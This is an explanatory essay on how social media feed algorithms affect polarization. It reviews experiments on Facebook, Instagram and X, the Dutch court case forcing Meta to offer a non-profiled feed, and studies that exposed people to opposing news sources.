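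Nyhan and colleagues conclude that changes like theirs can't fully counteract people's tendency to seek out congenial content. In the podcast, Nyhan suggested that people gravitate to such content when it becomes scarce, which partly offsets the cut.

Another possible explanation is that the demotion removed the least appealing like-minded posts. Suppose friends of the reader who favours rent control share ten posts that agree with her, and her chance of liking them falls in equal steps from 10% for the most appealing to 1% for the least. If she sees all ten, she likes 5.5% of them on average. If a demotion pushes the four least appealing off her screen, she likes 7.5% of the remaining six, although her tastes haven't changed and she isn't seeking more agreement. The same reasoning applies to the cross-cutting posts, because the extra ones came from further down the ranking and were presumably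 less appealing already.

Users still preferred like-minded content after three months of seeing less of it, but the experiment doesn't establish that the reduction strengthened this preference. Their total engagement with content from the other side increased, as we would expect from the publisher's data in *Engagement vs. Commitment*.

### Turning the ranking off

*How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) reports a companion experiment, run over the same three months, in which randomly chosen users got a chronological feed. The samples included about 23,000 people on Facebook and 21,000 on Instagram (Princeton SPIA, 2023).

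People given the chronological feed spent about a fifth less time on the platforms than the control group. The control group spent 73% more time than the average American user, and the chronological group 37% more, according to the Center for Social Media and Politics, in *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study* (2023). On Facebook, the chronological feed reduced uncivil posts by 43%, from about 3.2% of the feed to 1.8%, but it increased posts from untrustworthy sources by 69%, from 2.6% to 4.4%, and political posts by 15%.

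The table compares the chronological feed with the feed in Nyhan and colleagues' experiment. The chronological figures come from *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023). The last row excludes sources with no clear leaning.

| Share of the Facebook feed | Usual ranking | Like-minded sources demoted | Chronological |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like-minded sources | 53.7% | 36.2% | 48.1% |
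| Cross-cutting sources | 20.7% | 27.9% | 18.7% |
| All other sources | 25.6% | 35.9% | 33.2% |
| Cross-cutting, as a share of the first two rows | 28% | 44% | 28% |

Turning off the ranking lowered the like-minded share by 5.6 points, but it also lowered the cross-cutting share in almost the same proportion, so the first drop alone does not show that the algorithm had been building echo chambers. Ranking seems to have favoured sources with a political leaning over mixed ones, without much changing the balance between like-minded and cross-cutting sources. Messing notes in *Disaggregating 'Ideological Segregation'* that, for political posts alone, ranking showed people less from like-minded sources than the chronological feed did. Most of the imbalance was already present in whom people followed, though Facebook's suggestions may have influenced that too.

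After three months, the chronological group didn't differ significantly from the control group in affective polarization, views on issues, political knowledge or whether they voted.

Other experiments in the project also found little effect. One removed reshared posts from people's feeds, and another, reported in *The effects of political advertising on Facebook and Instagram* (2026), removed political advertisements for six weeks. In *Untrustworthy Sources on Facebook and Instagram in 2020*, Bergeron-Boutin, Nyhan and colleagues (2026) cut about 70% of the content from sources that repeatedly published misinformation, and again found no measurable effect on attitudes. Most exposure to those sources came from accounts that users had chosen to follow, according to AdNews' *STUDY* (2026). The null results are consistent, but they all come from one country, one company and one election, so a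 problem with that setting could affect every experiment.

### Emergency changes to the feed

After Guess and colleagues published their study, Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) pointed out in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* that Meta had made 63 temporary "break-glass" changes to Facebook's algorithm around the election to make unreliable news less visible. Because of these changes, which Guess and colleagues hadn't reported, the control group's ranked feed was not the one people normally had.

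Using a separate dataset from Meta, Bagchi and colleagues found that the share of news views going to untrustworthy content fell by about 24% from election day. Guess and colleagues had found 41% less untrustworthy content in the ranked feed than in the chronological one. If the emergency changes had cut untrustworthy content in the ranked feed by 24% throughout the experiment, the ordinary algorithm would still have shown 22% less than the chronological feed. The true correction is probably smaller, because the experiment had been running for nearly six weeks by election day. The estimate is rough, since the two studies define untrustworthy content differently, but it suggests that the emergency changes only widened a gap that would have existed without them.

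The emergency changes' effect on the findings about opinion is harder to estimate. If Facebook's normal ranking makes people angrier, a comparison with an unusually calm version might miss it. This objection applies less to Nyhan and colleagues' experiment, because both of its groups had ranked feeds and the emergency changes presumably reached both, but it also compared two versions of a calmer Facebook.

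In September 2024, *Science*, which had published the chronological-feed paper, printed the criticism with an editorial warning that the measures may have influenced the conclusions, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report quoted by Slashdot in *Science Editors Raise New Doubts on Meta's Claims It Isn't Polarizing*. Guess and colleagues had acknowledged in their paper that a different ranking system might give different results. This general caveat was fair, but readers also needed to know that the ranking had changed during the study.

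The argument then widened to Meta's role. González-Bailón and Lazer (2025), in *Scientific standards suffer from misrepresenting past work*, rejected other researchers' charge that the project had let Meta control the coding of its variables. *Reply to González-Bailón and Lazer* answered that relying on a platform's own classifiers makes findings hard to replicate, and that none of the original papers explicitly mentioned the break-glass measures. Iyer quotes Michael Wagner, whom the project appointed as its independent observer, as saying that Meta "set the agenda" in ways that reduced the researchers' independence, but also that the studies are rigorous and carefully checked.

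Wagner's judgement seems about right. Nothing in the dispute suggests that anyone falsified a result, but Meta could change the conditions of the experiment without telling the study's readers, and outsiders can't rerun it. In *Is The Best Social Science Good Enough?*, the political scientist Kevin Munger argues that nobody can, because the Facebook and Instagram of 2020 no longer exist. Nyhan told the podcast that feeds in 2020 consisted of accounts people had chosen to follow. Recommended posts from strangers have since taken up more of the feed, so homophily in whom people follow may now matter less and the algorithm more.

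### Three months against many years

Most of the participants had presumably used Facebook for years. *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* (Bak-Coleman, Lewandowsky and colleagues, 2025) compares such experiments to asking long-time users of the language app Duolingo to stop for a week. They would remain just as fluent, but that wouldn't mean the app had taught them nothing. Likewise, a feed might have helped form someone's opinions even if changing the feed later doesn't undo them.

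Nyhan and colleagues accept much of this. They write that their design can't capture effects that built up over years, and that increasing like-minded content might polarize people more than reducing it depolarizes them. They chose to reduce it for ethical reasons. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) later tested a change in both directions on X, where the algorithmic feed did shift some political opinions.

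If years of Facebook use had fixed people's opinions, newer users should have responded more. Nyhan and colleagues found no sign that the effects differed by age or by how long people had been on Facebook. This is useful evidence against the objection, though a new user in 2020 could have spent the previous decade on Twitter or watching cable news.

The experiment's length can't be the whole explanation either, and the kind of content demoted may matter more. In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) changed people's feelings towards the other party within ten days by reranking posts on X that expressed hostility to that party or antidemocratic attitudes. Nyhan and colleagues demoted content from like-minded sources whether or not it was hostile, and uncivil posts fell only from 3.15% of the feed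 to 2.81%.

### What people learn to post

All of these experiments changed what some users saw but not how people posted. Clementson (2026), in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*, argues that they therefore miss a second effect of ranking. When an algorithm brings some kinds of messages more attention, people learn which kinds spread and gradually post more of them. This changes the supply of posts for everyone, including people with chronological feeds.

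Suppose a tenants' campaigner writes both measured and furious posts about rent control. Before Facebook ranked its feed, 20% of her posts were furious. Furious posts do better under ranking, so over a few years she raises their share to 60%. The algorithm also favours them, so they make up 65% of what her followers see from her. Researchers then switch a few of those followers to a chronological feed, where 60% of her posts are furious. The experiment therefore measures a ranking effect of five percentage points, but the full effect since ranking began is 45.

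Someone who writes for a Facebook audience had no reason to change what she wrote during the experiment, because almost none of her audience would have had an altered feed. Nyhan and colleagues' treatment group was about one in 20,000 of Facebook's American users. Bak-Coleman and colleagues make the same point with a power grid. If demand surges at a few substations, the rest of the grid compensates and nothing fails, but the same surge at many substations can black out the whole network, including those that had no surge. In both cases, comparing the substations that had a surge with those that didn't would show little difference.

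Munger goes further than Clementson and thinks social media's largest effect by far is the feedback audiences give producers. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, which reports an experiment on Twitter's ranking, similarly warns that if people have learned to write what the algorithm rewards, the algorithm's long-term effect on the anger and partisanship of posts may be greater than a comparison of two feeds shows.

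The argument explains how null results for individual users could coexist with a large effect on the public, but it doesn't show that such an effect exists. Studies of whole regions come closer to showing this, because they include any change in what people post. Bak-Coleman and colleagues report that studies using regional differences in the spread of the internet or social media fairly consistently link that spread to more polarization, lower trust or more hate crime. But these studies measure the arrival of the technology as a whole, so they can't isolate the effect of ranking algorithms; the campaigner might have learned to be furious from likes alone.

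To separate the two, a platform could change the feeds of whole clusters of connected users, removing the algorithm's rewards for people who post as well as for people who read. Bak-Coleman and colleagues recommend recruiting such clusters. The experiment would have to last long enough for the campaigner to notice that her furious posts were doing less well and try something else.

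## The X experiment that switched the feed algorithm on and off

Turning off Facebook's ranking in 2020 had no detectable effect on people's political views, but most of them had presumably been using the ranked feed for years. To learn how people change when they start using an algorithm, researchers need users who haven't been using one. X has such users because it lets people choose between the ranked "For You" feed and a chronological feed of the accounts they follow. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) used that choice to switch the algorithm on for some people and off for others.

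The researchers ran the study independently of X. The polling company YouGov recruited Americans who used X at least several times a month. They answered a survey in July 2023, and the researchers randomly assigned each of them to one of the two feeds. Participants earned $2.50 for staying on that feed and answering a second survey about seven weeks later. Of the 4,965 people who finished, about 85% said they had used their assigned feed always or most of the time.

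Before the experiment, 3,759 participants used the ranked feed, which is X's default, and 1,206 used the chronological one. About half of each group had to switch feeds. The researchers compared the people who switched with those who had started on the same feed and stayed on it.

| | Chronological throughout | Switched algorithm on | Algorithm throughout | Switched algorithm off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
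| Shared Republican policy priorities | 37.8% | 42.5% | 43.3% | 44.3% |
| Called Trump investigations unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% | 23.4% | 22.4% |
| Had no positive view of Zelensky | 33.4% | 40.9% | 41.0% | 40.2% |
| Used X at least as much as before | 76.8% | 82.1% | 80.5% | 78.9% |

People who switched the algorithm on were 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritize issues that matter to Republicans, such as inflation, immigration and crime. They were 5.5 points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, and 7.4 points less likely to view Ukrainian President Volodymyr Zelensky positively. The margins of error are wide. The effect on views of the Trump investigations, for instance, could be anywhere from about one point to ten. Switching the algorithm off changed none of these answers by more than a point, and none of the changes was statistically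 significant.

The answers in the first column of the table differ from those in the other three, which are much alike. Everyone in those three columns had used the algorithm before or during the experiment, so we would expect this pattern if the algorithm's effects last after people turn it off. But people had chosen their own starting feeds, so comparisons between the two halves of the table aren't randomized.

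A significant result in one group and an insignificant one in another don't prove that the two effects differ. The researchers also combined all the questions about policy and current events into one index. Switching the algorithm on moved the index 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. If switching it off had undone this, the index would have moved 0.12 the other way, but it moved 0.02 in the same direction. A rough calculation from the published margins of error suggests that chance would produce a mismatch this large less than 1% of the time. For the Trump question alone, the mismatch could be due to chance.

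Neither switch affected a combined measure of partisanship and affective polarization. The estimates were within 0.004 standard deviations of zero, and the margins of error rule out effects larger than about 0.04. People's views on particular issues changed, but they didn't change parties or become more hostile to the other one. Most of the change seems to have been among Republicans and independents, while Democrats' views barely changed. The researchers caution that their sample is too small to test this difference reliably. If the pattern is real, seven weeks of the algorithm left Republicans and Democrats slightly further apart on the issues.

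### What the algorithm promoted

Some participants installed a browser extension that saved the first 100 posts in each of their two feeds. Posts in the ranked feed averaged 13,212 likes, compared with 2,781 in the chronological feed. News organizations supplied 11% of the ranked posts and 27% of the chronological ones, while political activists supplied 27% of the ranked posts and 22% of the chronological ones. Conservative posts made up 17.1% of the ranked feed and 14.6% of the chronological feed, and liberal posts made up 33% of the ranked feed and 32% of the chronological feed.

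Liberal posts were therefore about twice as common as conservative ones in both feeds, as expected in a sample with more than twice as many Democrats as Republicans. The algorithm raised the conservative share of political posts from 5.4% to 9.3% for Democrats and from 52.4% to 54.2% for Republicans and independents, so it didn't simply give each side more of its own politics. Ranking made Democrats' feeds more diverse, as measured by a count of cross-cutting posts. The exception was posts by activists, where the algorithm promoted the user's own side more strongly for both groups.

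The computer scientist Walter Quattrociocchi doubts that the algorithm has a political aim. He told Science Media Centre Spain that it promotes whatever attracts engagement, and that the engaging political posts in this setting happened to be conservative (*Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions*, 2026). That fits the evidence that the most popular posts on X express values closer to Republicans' than to Democrats'. Gauthier and colleagues cite an earlier study which found that the algorithm Twitter introduced in 2016 already favoured right-wing content, so Elon Musk's later purchase of the company can't be the whole explanation.

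### How a follow outlasts the algorithm

Gauthier and colleagues think the effects persist because the algorithm changes whom people follow. The "For You" feed includes posts from accounts users don't follow, and users start following some of the ones they like. Those accounts' posts then appear in the chronological feed too, so users continue to see them after the algorithm is switched off.

Suppose a user with the chronological feed follows 200 accounts, 16 of them conservative. The conservative accounts each post twice a day and the others once, so conservatives supply 32 of his 216 daily posts, or 15%. He then switches to the ranked feed and follows eight conservative activists he discovers there, who each post three times a day. Conservatives now make up only 24 of the 208 accounts he follows (12%), but they supply 56 of the 240 daily posts from those accounts (23%). If he switches back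 to the chronological feed, the figure will still be 23% because he still follows the activists.

The data on who people followed come from participants who let the researchers look up their accounts. Among the 556 who had started on the chronological feed, the rate of following conservative accounts was 11.7% for those who switched the algorithm on and 8.0% for those who didn't. Conservative activists accounted for the whole increase in follows of political activists, and follows of liberal accounts and news outlets did not change significantly. Among the 1,831 who had started on the ranked feed, switching it off made almost no difference (10.0% against 9.8%).

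The researchers describe the 3.7 points as an increase in the likelihood of following any conservative account, but the margin of error they report, just over three points either way, seems too small for that. For a yes-or-no outcome in a sample of 556, the margin would be about five points, and the difference could easily be due to chance. The published margin fits better if the figures are the average share of a person's followed accounts that are conservative, and another chart in the paper labels the outcome as a share. If so, the result is statistically significant, though the true increase could be as small as half a point.

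The researchers also collected the lists of followed accounts only after the experiment, so they didn't observe anyone adding an account. With fewer than 300 people in each group, those who switched the algorithm on might have followed more conservatives from the start. The saved posts provide a partial check. The two groups' chronological feeds had similar content before the experiment, but afterwards the chronological feeds of people who had switched the algorithm on contained nine percentage points more posts from conservative accounts, an increase of 60%.

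This is the best evidence for persistence because it describes what these people would have seen if they had switched back, but it comes from a small group. Only 599 people ran the extension after the experiment. If about a quarter of them had started on the chronological feed, as in the full sample, the comparison involves roughly 140 people. The true increase could be anywhere from three to 15 points.

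The researchers did not switch the algorithm on and then off again for the same users. They infer that its effect persists from two separate groups: one followed new accounts after the algorithm was switched on, and the other's follows did not change after it was switched off. Members of the second group had mostly been using the algorithm for an unknown length of time. A longer experiment could test persistence directly by returning half of the first group to the chronological feed for another seven weeks.

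### Other explanations for the lasting effect

Opinions may last without new follows to reinforce them. Someone who decides in August that the Trump investigations are unfair may still think so in October, whichever accounts she reads. Follows and opinions both changed in the experiment, but the researchers didn't assign follows at random, so they can't separate the effect of new follows on opinions from the effect of seven weeks of ranked posts.

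Switching the algorithm on increased the share of conservative posts in users' feeds, but switching it off left that share about the same. After the algorithm was switched off, its long-time users saw more posts from both liberal and conservative news outlets and fewer from liberal activists, so their feeds didn't clearly shift to the left. This may be because of the accounts they already followed, which would support the proposed mechanism.

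People who choose a chronological feed may also respond differently to an algorithm. In this sample they were slightly older, more likely to be white and college-educated, and more likely to use X for news. Gauthier and colleagues reweighted the groups to match on such characteristics and still found the asymmetry, but they acknowledge that they couldn't adjust for unmeasured traits, such as a desire for control. Since the ranked feed is X's default, many of these people had probably already tried and left it, so the experiment may not show how a new user would react.

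The follow mechanism is plausible and has some direct support, but the lasting effect probably has several causes. If the mechanism explains even part of the effect, it supports Messing's concession that Facebook's 2015 study had overlooked the influence of friend recommendations. Users still choose whom to follow, though, and partisans prefer their own side. The neighbour needed the algorithm to find the eight activists, but he followed them because he liked what they posted.

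This also complicates the claim that algorithms are easier to correct than people, because after a company changes its ranking, users will still follow the accounts they began following under the old one.

### Moving hostile posts down the feed

In an experiment on X published in *Science* in November 2025, Piccardi and colleagues kept the ranked feed but changed the position of hostile political posts. They recruited Democrats and Republicans in the summer of 2024, during the presidential campaign, and 1,256 completed the study. Each installed a browser extension that sent the posts in their "For You" feed to a language model before displaying them. The model checked political posts for eight attitudes, including hostility to the other party, support for political violence and opposition to cooperation between the parties. A post counted as hostile if it expressed at least four of them.

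After three days with their normal feeds, participants spent a week in one of two experiments. In one, the extension pushed hostile posts far down the feed for half of the 727 participants. In the other, it inserted extra hostile posts that matched the participant's own politics for half of the 529 participants. The other half of each group kept their usual feeds. Everyone rated their feelings towards the other party on a scale from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm).

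People who saw fewer hostile posts finished 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party than their comparison group, and people who saw more finished 2.5 degrees colder. The researchers estimate that feelings between the US parties have taken about three years to change by that much. Both results were barely statistically significant, with confidence intervals running from almost zero to more than four degrees.

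Participants normally saw about 158 posts a day, about 17 of them hostile. The first treatment cut the number of hostile posts by 91%, or about 15 a day, while the second raised it by 23%, or about four. If the effect were proportional to the number of posts, the cut would have had about four times the effect of the increase. A few extra insults from one's own side may do more harm than removing many hostile posts does good, but the estimates are too imprecise to tell.

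Gauthier and colleagues found no change in affective polarization after seven weeks, perhaps because switching X's whole algorithm on or off changes the amount of news, entertainment and activism together, and a chronological feed can be full of hostile posts too. The measures also differ, since Piccardi and colleagues asked only about the other party, the day after their experiment ended. Nobody knows how long their effect lasts, but a company that adopted their ranking could keep it running permanently, and it works without anyone having to unfollow a friend.

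Showing people fewer hostile posts might reduce engagement on X. Piccardi and colleagues report no significant change in likes or reposts, but people who saw fewer hostile posts liked 4.2% of what they saw, compared with 5.0% in the comparison group, and reposted 0.5%, compared with 0.7%. With samples this small, the study could have missed a drop large enough to matter to the company. Someone would also have to decide which posts are hostile. Chenyan Jia, one of the researchers, told Northeastern University that they had moved posts rather than removing them because of concerns about censorship.

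### The right to a feed without profiling

European law instead leaves the decision to the user. Article 38 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to offer at least one feed that isn't based on profiling, the use of personal data to predict what someone wants to see. Article 27(3) requires platforms to let users choose and change their feed directly and easily, and Article 25 bans manipulative design.

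In *We filed a complaint against Meta* (2025), the Dutch digital rights group Bits of Freedom accused Meta of undermining this right. Facebook and Instagram did have chronological feeds, but EDRi's *Judge in the Bits of Freedom vs. Meta lawsuit* describes how Meta hid the option behind a logo and returned users to the profiled feed each time they opened the app. People who chose the chronological feed also lost direct access to features such as private messages.

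Bits of Freedom complained to the Irish regulator in April 2025 and then sued in Amsterdam. On 2 October 2025, the district court ordered Meta to make the option easy to find for Dutch users and to keep it on until they changed it. According to *Ineffective by design* (Fabbri, 2026), the court reasoned that a user who moves from one part of the app to another hasn't decided to go back to profiling, and that having to make the same choice repeatedly produces "choice fatigue".

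The court gave Meta two weeks to make the changes because the Netherlands was about to hold an election. Meta said the work would take at least six to twelve months, and an appeal court suspended the order until the end of the year. Meta made the changes on 6 January 2026, more than two months after the vote. According to the Amsterdam Court of Appeal's *Judgment* (2026), about 4% of users still had to wait until mid-March.

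That judgment upheld the order and doubled the maximum penalty to €10 million, which Meta would reach after 100 days of non-compliance at €100,000 a day. Bits of Freedom had asked for a maximum of €100 million. Meta had stopped contesting the breach in the appeal, though it still disagreed and planned to argue the point in full proceedings. In May, Bits of Freedom reported that Meta had taken the case to the Dutch Supreme Court.

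The order applies only in the Netherlands. The European Commission is the main enforcer against the largest platforms, but Fabbri writes that as of July 2026 it had not officially interpreted Article 27(3). Its recent cases concern other duties. In November 2026 it reached a preliminary finding that TikTok's feed can lead users into "rabbit holes" of harmful videos. Isola (2026) explains in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* that this finding relies on Articles 34 and 35, which require platforms to assess and reduce risks. Meta has objected to draft EU guidelines that would have platforms present profiled and unprofiled feeds equally.

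### How many people would use it

There seems to be no public figure for how many Europeans use the option. Fabbri notes that in August 2025 the Commission was seeking outside experts to find out, among other things, how often users switch. Before the American experiment on X, 24% of participants used the chronological feed. That share is probably higher than in most places, because they were active users of a site that offers the two feeds as neighbouring tabs. Some other optional controls have few users. *Measuring Risk* (2026), from KGI, a research institute at Georgetown University, describes internal documents in which Meta correctly predicted that 99% of teenagers wouldn't use an opt-in reminder to take a break.

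More people say they want a chronological feed than seem to use one. In YouGov's *Frequent social media users are more likely to prefer the algorithm*, 46% of Americans preferred chronological feeds and 26% preferred algorithmic ones. Among the heaviest social media users, 38% preferred chronological feeds and 44% preferred algorithmic ones. Sky TG24's *Feed social* (2026), which reported the poll in August, suggests that frequent users get used to the algorithm and learn to like it. It is just as possible that people who like the algorithm use social media more. On X in 2023, however, people who had chosen the chronological feed used the platform slightly more often than those on the algorithmic feed.

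Many people keep whatever feed a platform gives them, so the default may matter more than the option to change it. In September 2026, Hutchinson reported in *Will removing algorithmic sorting improve social media?* on a move by Australia's government to make chronological feeds the default. According to Channel 4 News' *Should social media algorithms be opt-in?* (2026), Australia's parliament passed online safety laws with a measure on algorithms in November, and the campaigners behind the idea now want Britain to make recommendation algorithms opt-in.

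### What an off switch leaves in place

EDRi's *Court again rules in favour of Bits of Freedom* describes the option Dutch users gained as a chronological feed of the accounts they follow. The neighbour's chronological feed would still contain the eight activists he found through the algorithm. He could unfollow them, but he followed them because he liked them. A platform might help by marking the accounts that a user first found through a recommendation. The Dutch orders don't require this, since they cover only the choice of feed.

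Turning off the algorithm also can't add views missing from a user's network. If she follows almost nobody who opposes rent control, a chronological feed will show her almost nothing against it. It may show her even less than a ranked feed would, because the algorithm sometimes adds posts from people on the other side whom she doesn't follow, as it did for Democrats on X.

A feed can also favour one political side without profiling its users. One that showed everybody the most popular posts would use no personal data and would seem to satisfy Article 38. But if X's ranked feed favoured conservatives in 2023 because their posts were popular, this feed might have favoured them too.

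The right to switch off the algorithm still has value. The Dutch courts defended it on the grounds of users' autonomy and freedom to gather information, and people can value control over their feeds whether or not it changes their opinions. Switching off the algorithm on X also gave people noticeably more news from established outlets. But as a remedy for echo chambers, the right would probably help new users most, because they could build their networks without seeing ranked posts from strangers, and help least those who have spent years following accounts an algorithm showed them.

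The Dutch ruling may offer a way to test this. Researchers could compare the accounts that new Instagram users follow in the Netherlands with those that new users follow in Belgium, where the court's order doesn't apply. But if very few Dutch users choose the chronological feed, even a large effect on those who do would be hard to detect.

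## Attempts to change what people choose and believe

A chronological feed does not change its users' habits or tastes, so some researchers have tried to change what people choose or how they judge it. They have asked people to imagine that the evidence had supported the opposite conclusion, paid them to follow or watch sources from the other side, and made more varied sources easier to reach.

### Imagining the opposite result

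Five years after the death-penalty experiment, two of the three researchers who ran it tested a way to reduce the bias they had found. In *Considering the opposite*, Lord and colleagues argued that people misjudge evidence because they don't think of possibilities that conflict with their current beliefs. As before, they asked students who supported or opposed capital punishment to evaluate studies. They told some to be as fair and unbiased as they could, and others to ask themselves at every step whether they would have rated the study the same way if it had favoured the other side. The question reduced bias more than the appeal to fairness did. A second experiment, on how people test their impressions of someone's personality, gave a similar result.

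People who look for flaws in an unwelcome study probably think they are already being fair, so the question gives them something new to do, while an appeal to fairness does not. The question also seems to help experts. In *Overcoming the Inevitable Anchoring Effect*, Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer (2000) studied anchoring, the influence of a suggested number on a person's own estimate. Experts who listed arguments against the suggested number were less influenced by it.

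In 2015 the psychologist Carey Morewedge and his colleagues reported that people who had played a training game or watched a video about confirmation bias and similar errors still made fewer of them at least two months later. But the researchers measured this with set problems, and people scrolling through a feed have nobody to remind them that they might be biased.

Fairer ratings may also matter less than they seem to, because participants in Guess and Coppock's experiments learned even from studies they rated poorly. And the reader who favours rent control can imagine the opposite result only for a study she has opened, so the exercise doesn't help with articles that never reach her.

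### Eleven dollars to follow a bot

Bail, Argyle and colleagues (2018), in *Exposure to opposing views on social media can increase political polarization*, tried to show people posts from the other political side. In October 2017 they surveyed 1,652 Democrats and Republicans who used Twitter at least three times a week. A week later they offered a randomly chosen group $11 to follow a bot for a month. They told this group that the bot would retweet 24 messages a day, but not what the messages would be about. Democrats were given a conservative bot and Republicans a liberal one, and both bots drew their retweets from a list of 4,176 politicians, commentators, media organizations and campaign groups.

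About 65% of the Democrats and 57% of the Republicans agreed to follow a bot. They could earn up to $18 more by answering weekly questions about its tweets. To check that people were looking, each bot also posted a picture of an animal twice a day and deleted it before the survey, in which participants had to name the animal. About half of those who followed the bots named it correctly.

Republicans in the treatment group finished 0.12 points more conservative than the comparison group on a seven-point scale. Democrats finished 0.02 points more liberal, which could easily be chance. For the 53 Republicans who answered every question about the tweets correctly, the researchers estimated a shift of 0.60 points.

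The researchers didn't directly observe closer attention producing a stronger reaction, though the larger figure may suggest it. Their method assumes that the bot affected only the people who complied, so it attributes the whole group's change to them. For example, 121 of the 316 Republicans in the treatment group answered some of the questions correctly. Attributing the group's average change of 0.12 points entirely to those 121 gives the published estimate of 0.31 for them. All these figures depend on the original estimate of 0.12, and its true value could be anywhere from about 0.03 to 0.21.

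Bail and colleagues couldn't establish why the Republicans moved away from what they read. They point out that the bots retweeted prominent people, who are more polarized than the public, and that Republicans may have been reacting against an elite. Party loyalty could also explain the shift, because a Democratic senator's tweet shows which party backs a policy. Coppock's claim about parallel updating doesn't cover such messages.

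The idea that opposing information can strengthen a belief is called the backfire effect. It became famous through a 2010 experiment by Jason Reifler and Brendan Nyhan, who later led the Facebook study of like-minded content. Conservatives who read a correction of the claim that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction before the 2003 invasion became more likely to believe the claim. Other researchers have mostly failed to replicate the effect. Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter tested corrections on 52 political issues with more than 10,000 people, and none backfired.

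A factual correction is very different from a month of partisan tweets, though, so those results don't show that Bail and colleagues were wrong. Experiments in which people followed or watched the other side's news for weeks are a better comparison.

### A free subscription to the other side

For *Social Media, News Consumption, and Polarization* (2021), Levy used Facebook ads to recruit Americans for a survey in February and March 2018. Near the end, a random third saw buttons for subscribing to four liberal outlets, such as MSNBC and the *New York Times*. Another third saw buttons for four conservative outlets, such as Fox News and the *Wall Street Journal*, and the rest saw none. Levy told participants that the outlets might expose them to new perspectives, but he didn't pay anyone to subscribe or remind them to read anything.

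Levy reports that 48% of people offered outlets from the other political side subscribed to at least one, compared with 59% of those offered outlets from their own side. Data from a browser extension that some participants had installed showed that they also visited the outlets' websites. Among people who subscribed, the liberal and conservative offers produced a difference in news diets about as large as the one between residents of New York and South Carolina.

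About two months later, 17,635 people answered a second survey. Levy measured affective polarization by asking them to rate their warmth towards each party from 0 to 100. The gap between the two ratings was 0.58 degrees smaller among people offered opposing outlets than among people offered congenial ones, and he estimates a difference of almost one degree for those who had subscribed. By his lowest estimate, the same gap widened by 3.8 degrees among Americans between 1996 and 2016.

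Levy compared these two groups with each other because people in the control group had dropped out at a different rate. Some of the difference between the two groups may therefore come from people who became more hostile after subscribing to their own side's outlets. That might help explain why Nyhan and colleagues, who compared a more mixed feed with the usual one, found no change in hostility on Facebook in 2020. They also changed the mix of all posts, from friends as well as news outlets.

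The subscriptions had no detectable effect on people's opinions on 20 questions in the news, such as new tariffs and the investigation into Russian interference in the 2016 election. The reverse happened on X, where the algorithm changed opinions but not hostility. Levy suggests that his participants came to understand the other party's reasoning without adopting its conclusions. Suppose the reader subscribes to a landlords' magazine and learns that the cost of repairs has risen sharply. Repairs don't matter much to her, so she still supports rent control, but she may stop assuming that everyone who opposes it is greedy.

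Levy also estimated what a balanced feed might achieve. In the control group, outlets from the other side supplied 17% of the partisan news in people's Facebook feeds. If each extra percentage point narrows the gap in warmth by 0.12 degrees, raising the share to 50% would narrow it by about four degrees, as much as it had widened in 20 years. That is a big extrapolation from a small effect over two months. By the same estimate, Facebook itself had added much less to the gap. Opposing outlets made up 19% of the partisan news sites people visited, and raising the feed's share to match would narrow the gap by only 0.24 degrees.

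### How much of the gap came from the algorithm

People who subscribed to opposing outlets saw fewer posts from them than people who subscribed to congenial outlets. To explain this, Levy treats the number of posts a person sees from an outlet as a product:

posts seen = *S* × *P* × *U*

Here *S* is 1 if she subscribes to the outlet and 0 if she doesn't, *P* is the share of her feed that the outlet fills if she subscribes, and *U* is the total number of posts she sees. Selective exposure reduces *S*, and a filter bubble reduces *P*.

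Suppose 59 of 100 people subscribe when offered an outlet that shares their views, and 48 of another 100 subscribe when offered one with opposing views. Facebook then shows each subscriber in the first group 30 posts from the outlet and each subscriber in the second group 20. The first group sees 1,770 posts in total and the second 960, a gap of 810. If only the number of subscribers had differed, with each seeing 20 posts, the gap would have been 11 × 20, or 220. If only the feed had differed, with 48 subscribers in each group, it would have been 48 × 10, or 480. The remaining 110 posts come from the 11 extra subscribers each seeing 10 extra posts.

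The post counts in this example are invented, but the algorithm was also the largest single cause of the gap in Levy's data. The gap also arose because people offered opposing outlets subscribed to fewer of them and spent a little less time on Facebook. Facebook's 2015 study found a smaller role for ranking, but it followed stories shared by friends, while Levy followed posts from the outlets' own pages, so the two results don't contradict each other.

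As in the 2015 study, the algorithm's share probably includes some of users' own preferences, because Facebook learns from their clicks. Still, a liberal who subscribes to Fox News has asked for its posts, and a system that gave more weight to subscriptions and less to clicks would show her more of them.

### Fox viewers who watched CNN

Broockman and Kalla (2025), in *Consuming Cross-cutting Media Causes Learning and Moderates Attitudes*, gave people much more exposure to the other side. They used data from internet-connected televisions to find households that watched a lot of Fox News and hardly any CNN. They told Picot, in *Priority Theme Spotlight*, that they first asked viewers which prime-time hours they would be willing to watch CNN if paid, and included only those who were willing.

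That left 763 people, who on average were 54 years old and watched 14 hours of Fox a week. The researchers paid 304 of them, chosen at random, $15 an hour to watch CNN instead for nearly four weeks in September 2020. To get the money, these viewers had to pass quizzes about the programmes, and they answered about 12 of 15 questions correctly. They watched 5.8 hours of CNN a week, according to Yale Alumni Magazine's *Changing the channel*.

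CNN and Fox covered different events during the experiment. CNN devoted 10,251 words to the severity of Covid-19 and Fox devoted 709, while Fox spent far more time on racial protests, according to News Literacy Matters' *Can changing your media diet change your attitudes* (2022). Broockman and Kalla call this partisan coverage filtering. Viewers of each channel learn facts that suit one side and never hear the others, so even a viewer who judged every report fairly would end up with a one-sided view of events.

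The viewers who switched learned some of what they had been missing. They were seven percentage points more likely than the comparison group to support voting by mail. They were 11 points less likely to think the president should prioritize containing violent protesters over the coronavirus, according to CJR's *On media diets, partisan filtering, and getting uncomfortable* (2022). Their ratings of Donald Trump fell by three points out of 100. But they voted the same way as the comparison group and held largely the same views on race, policing and climate change.

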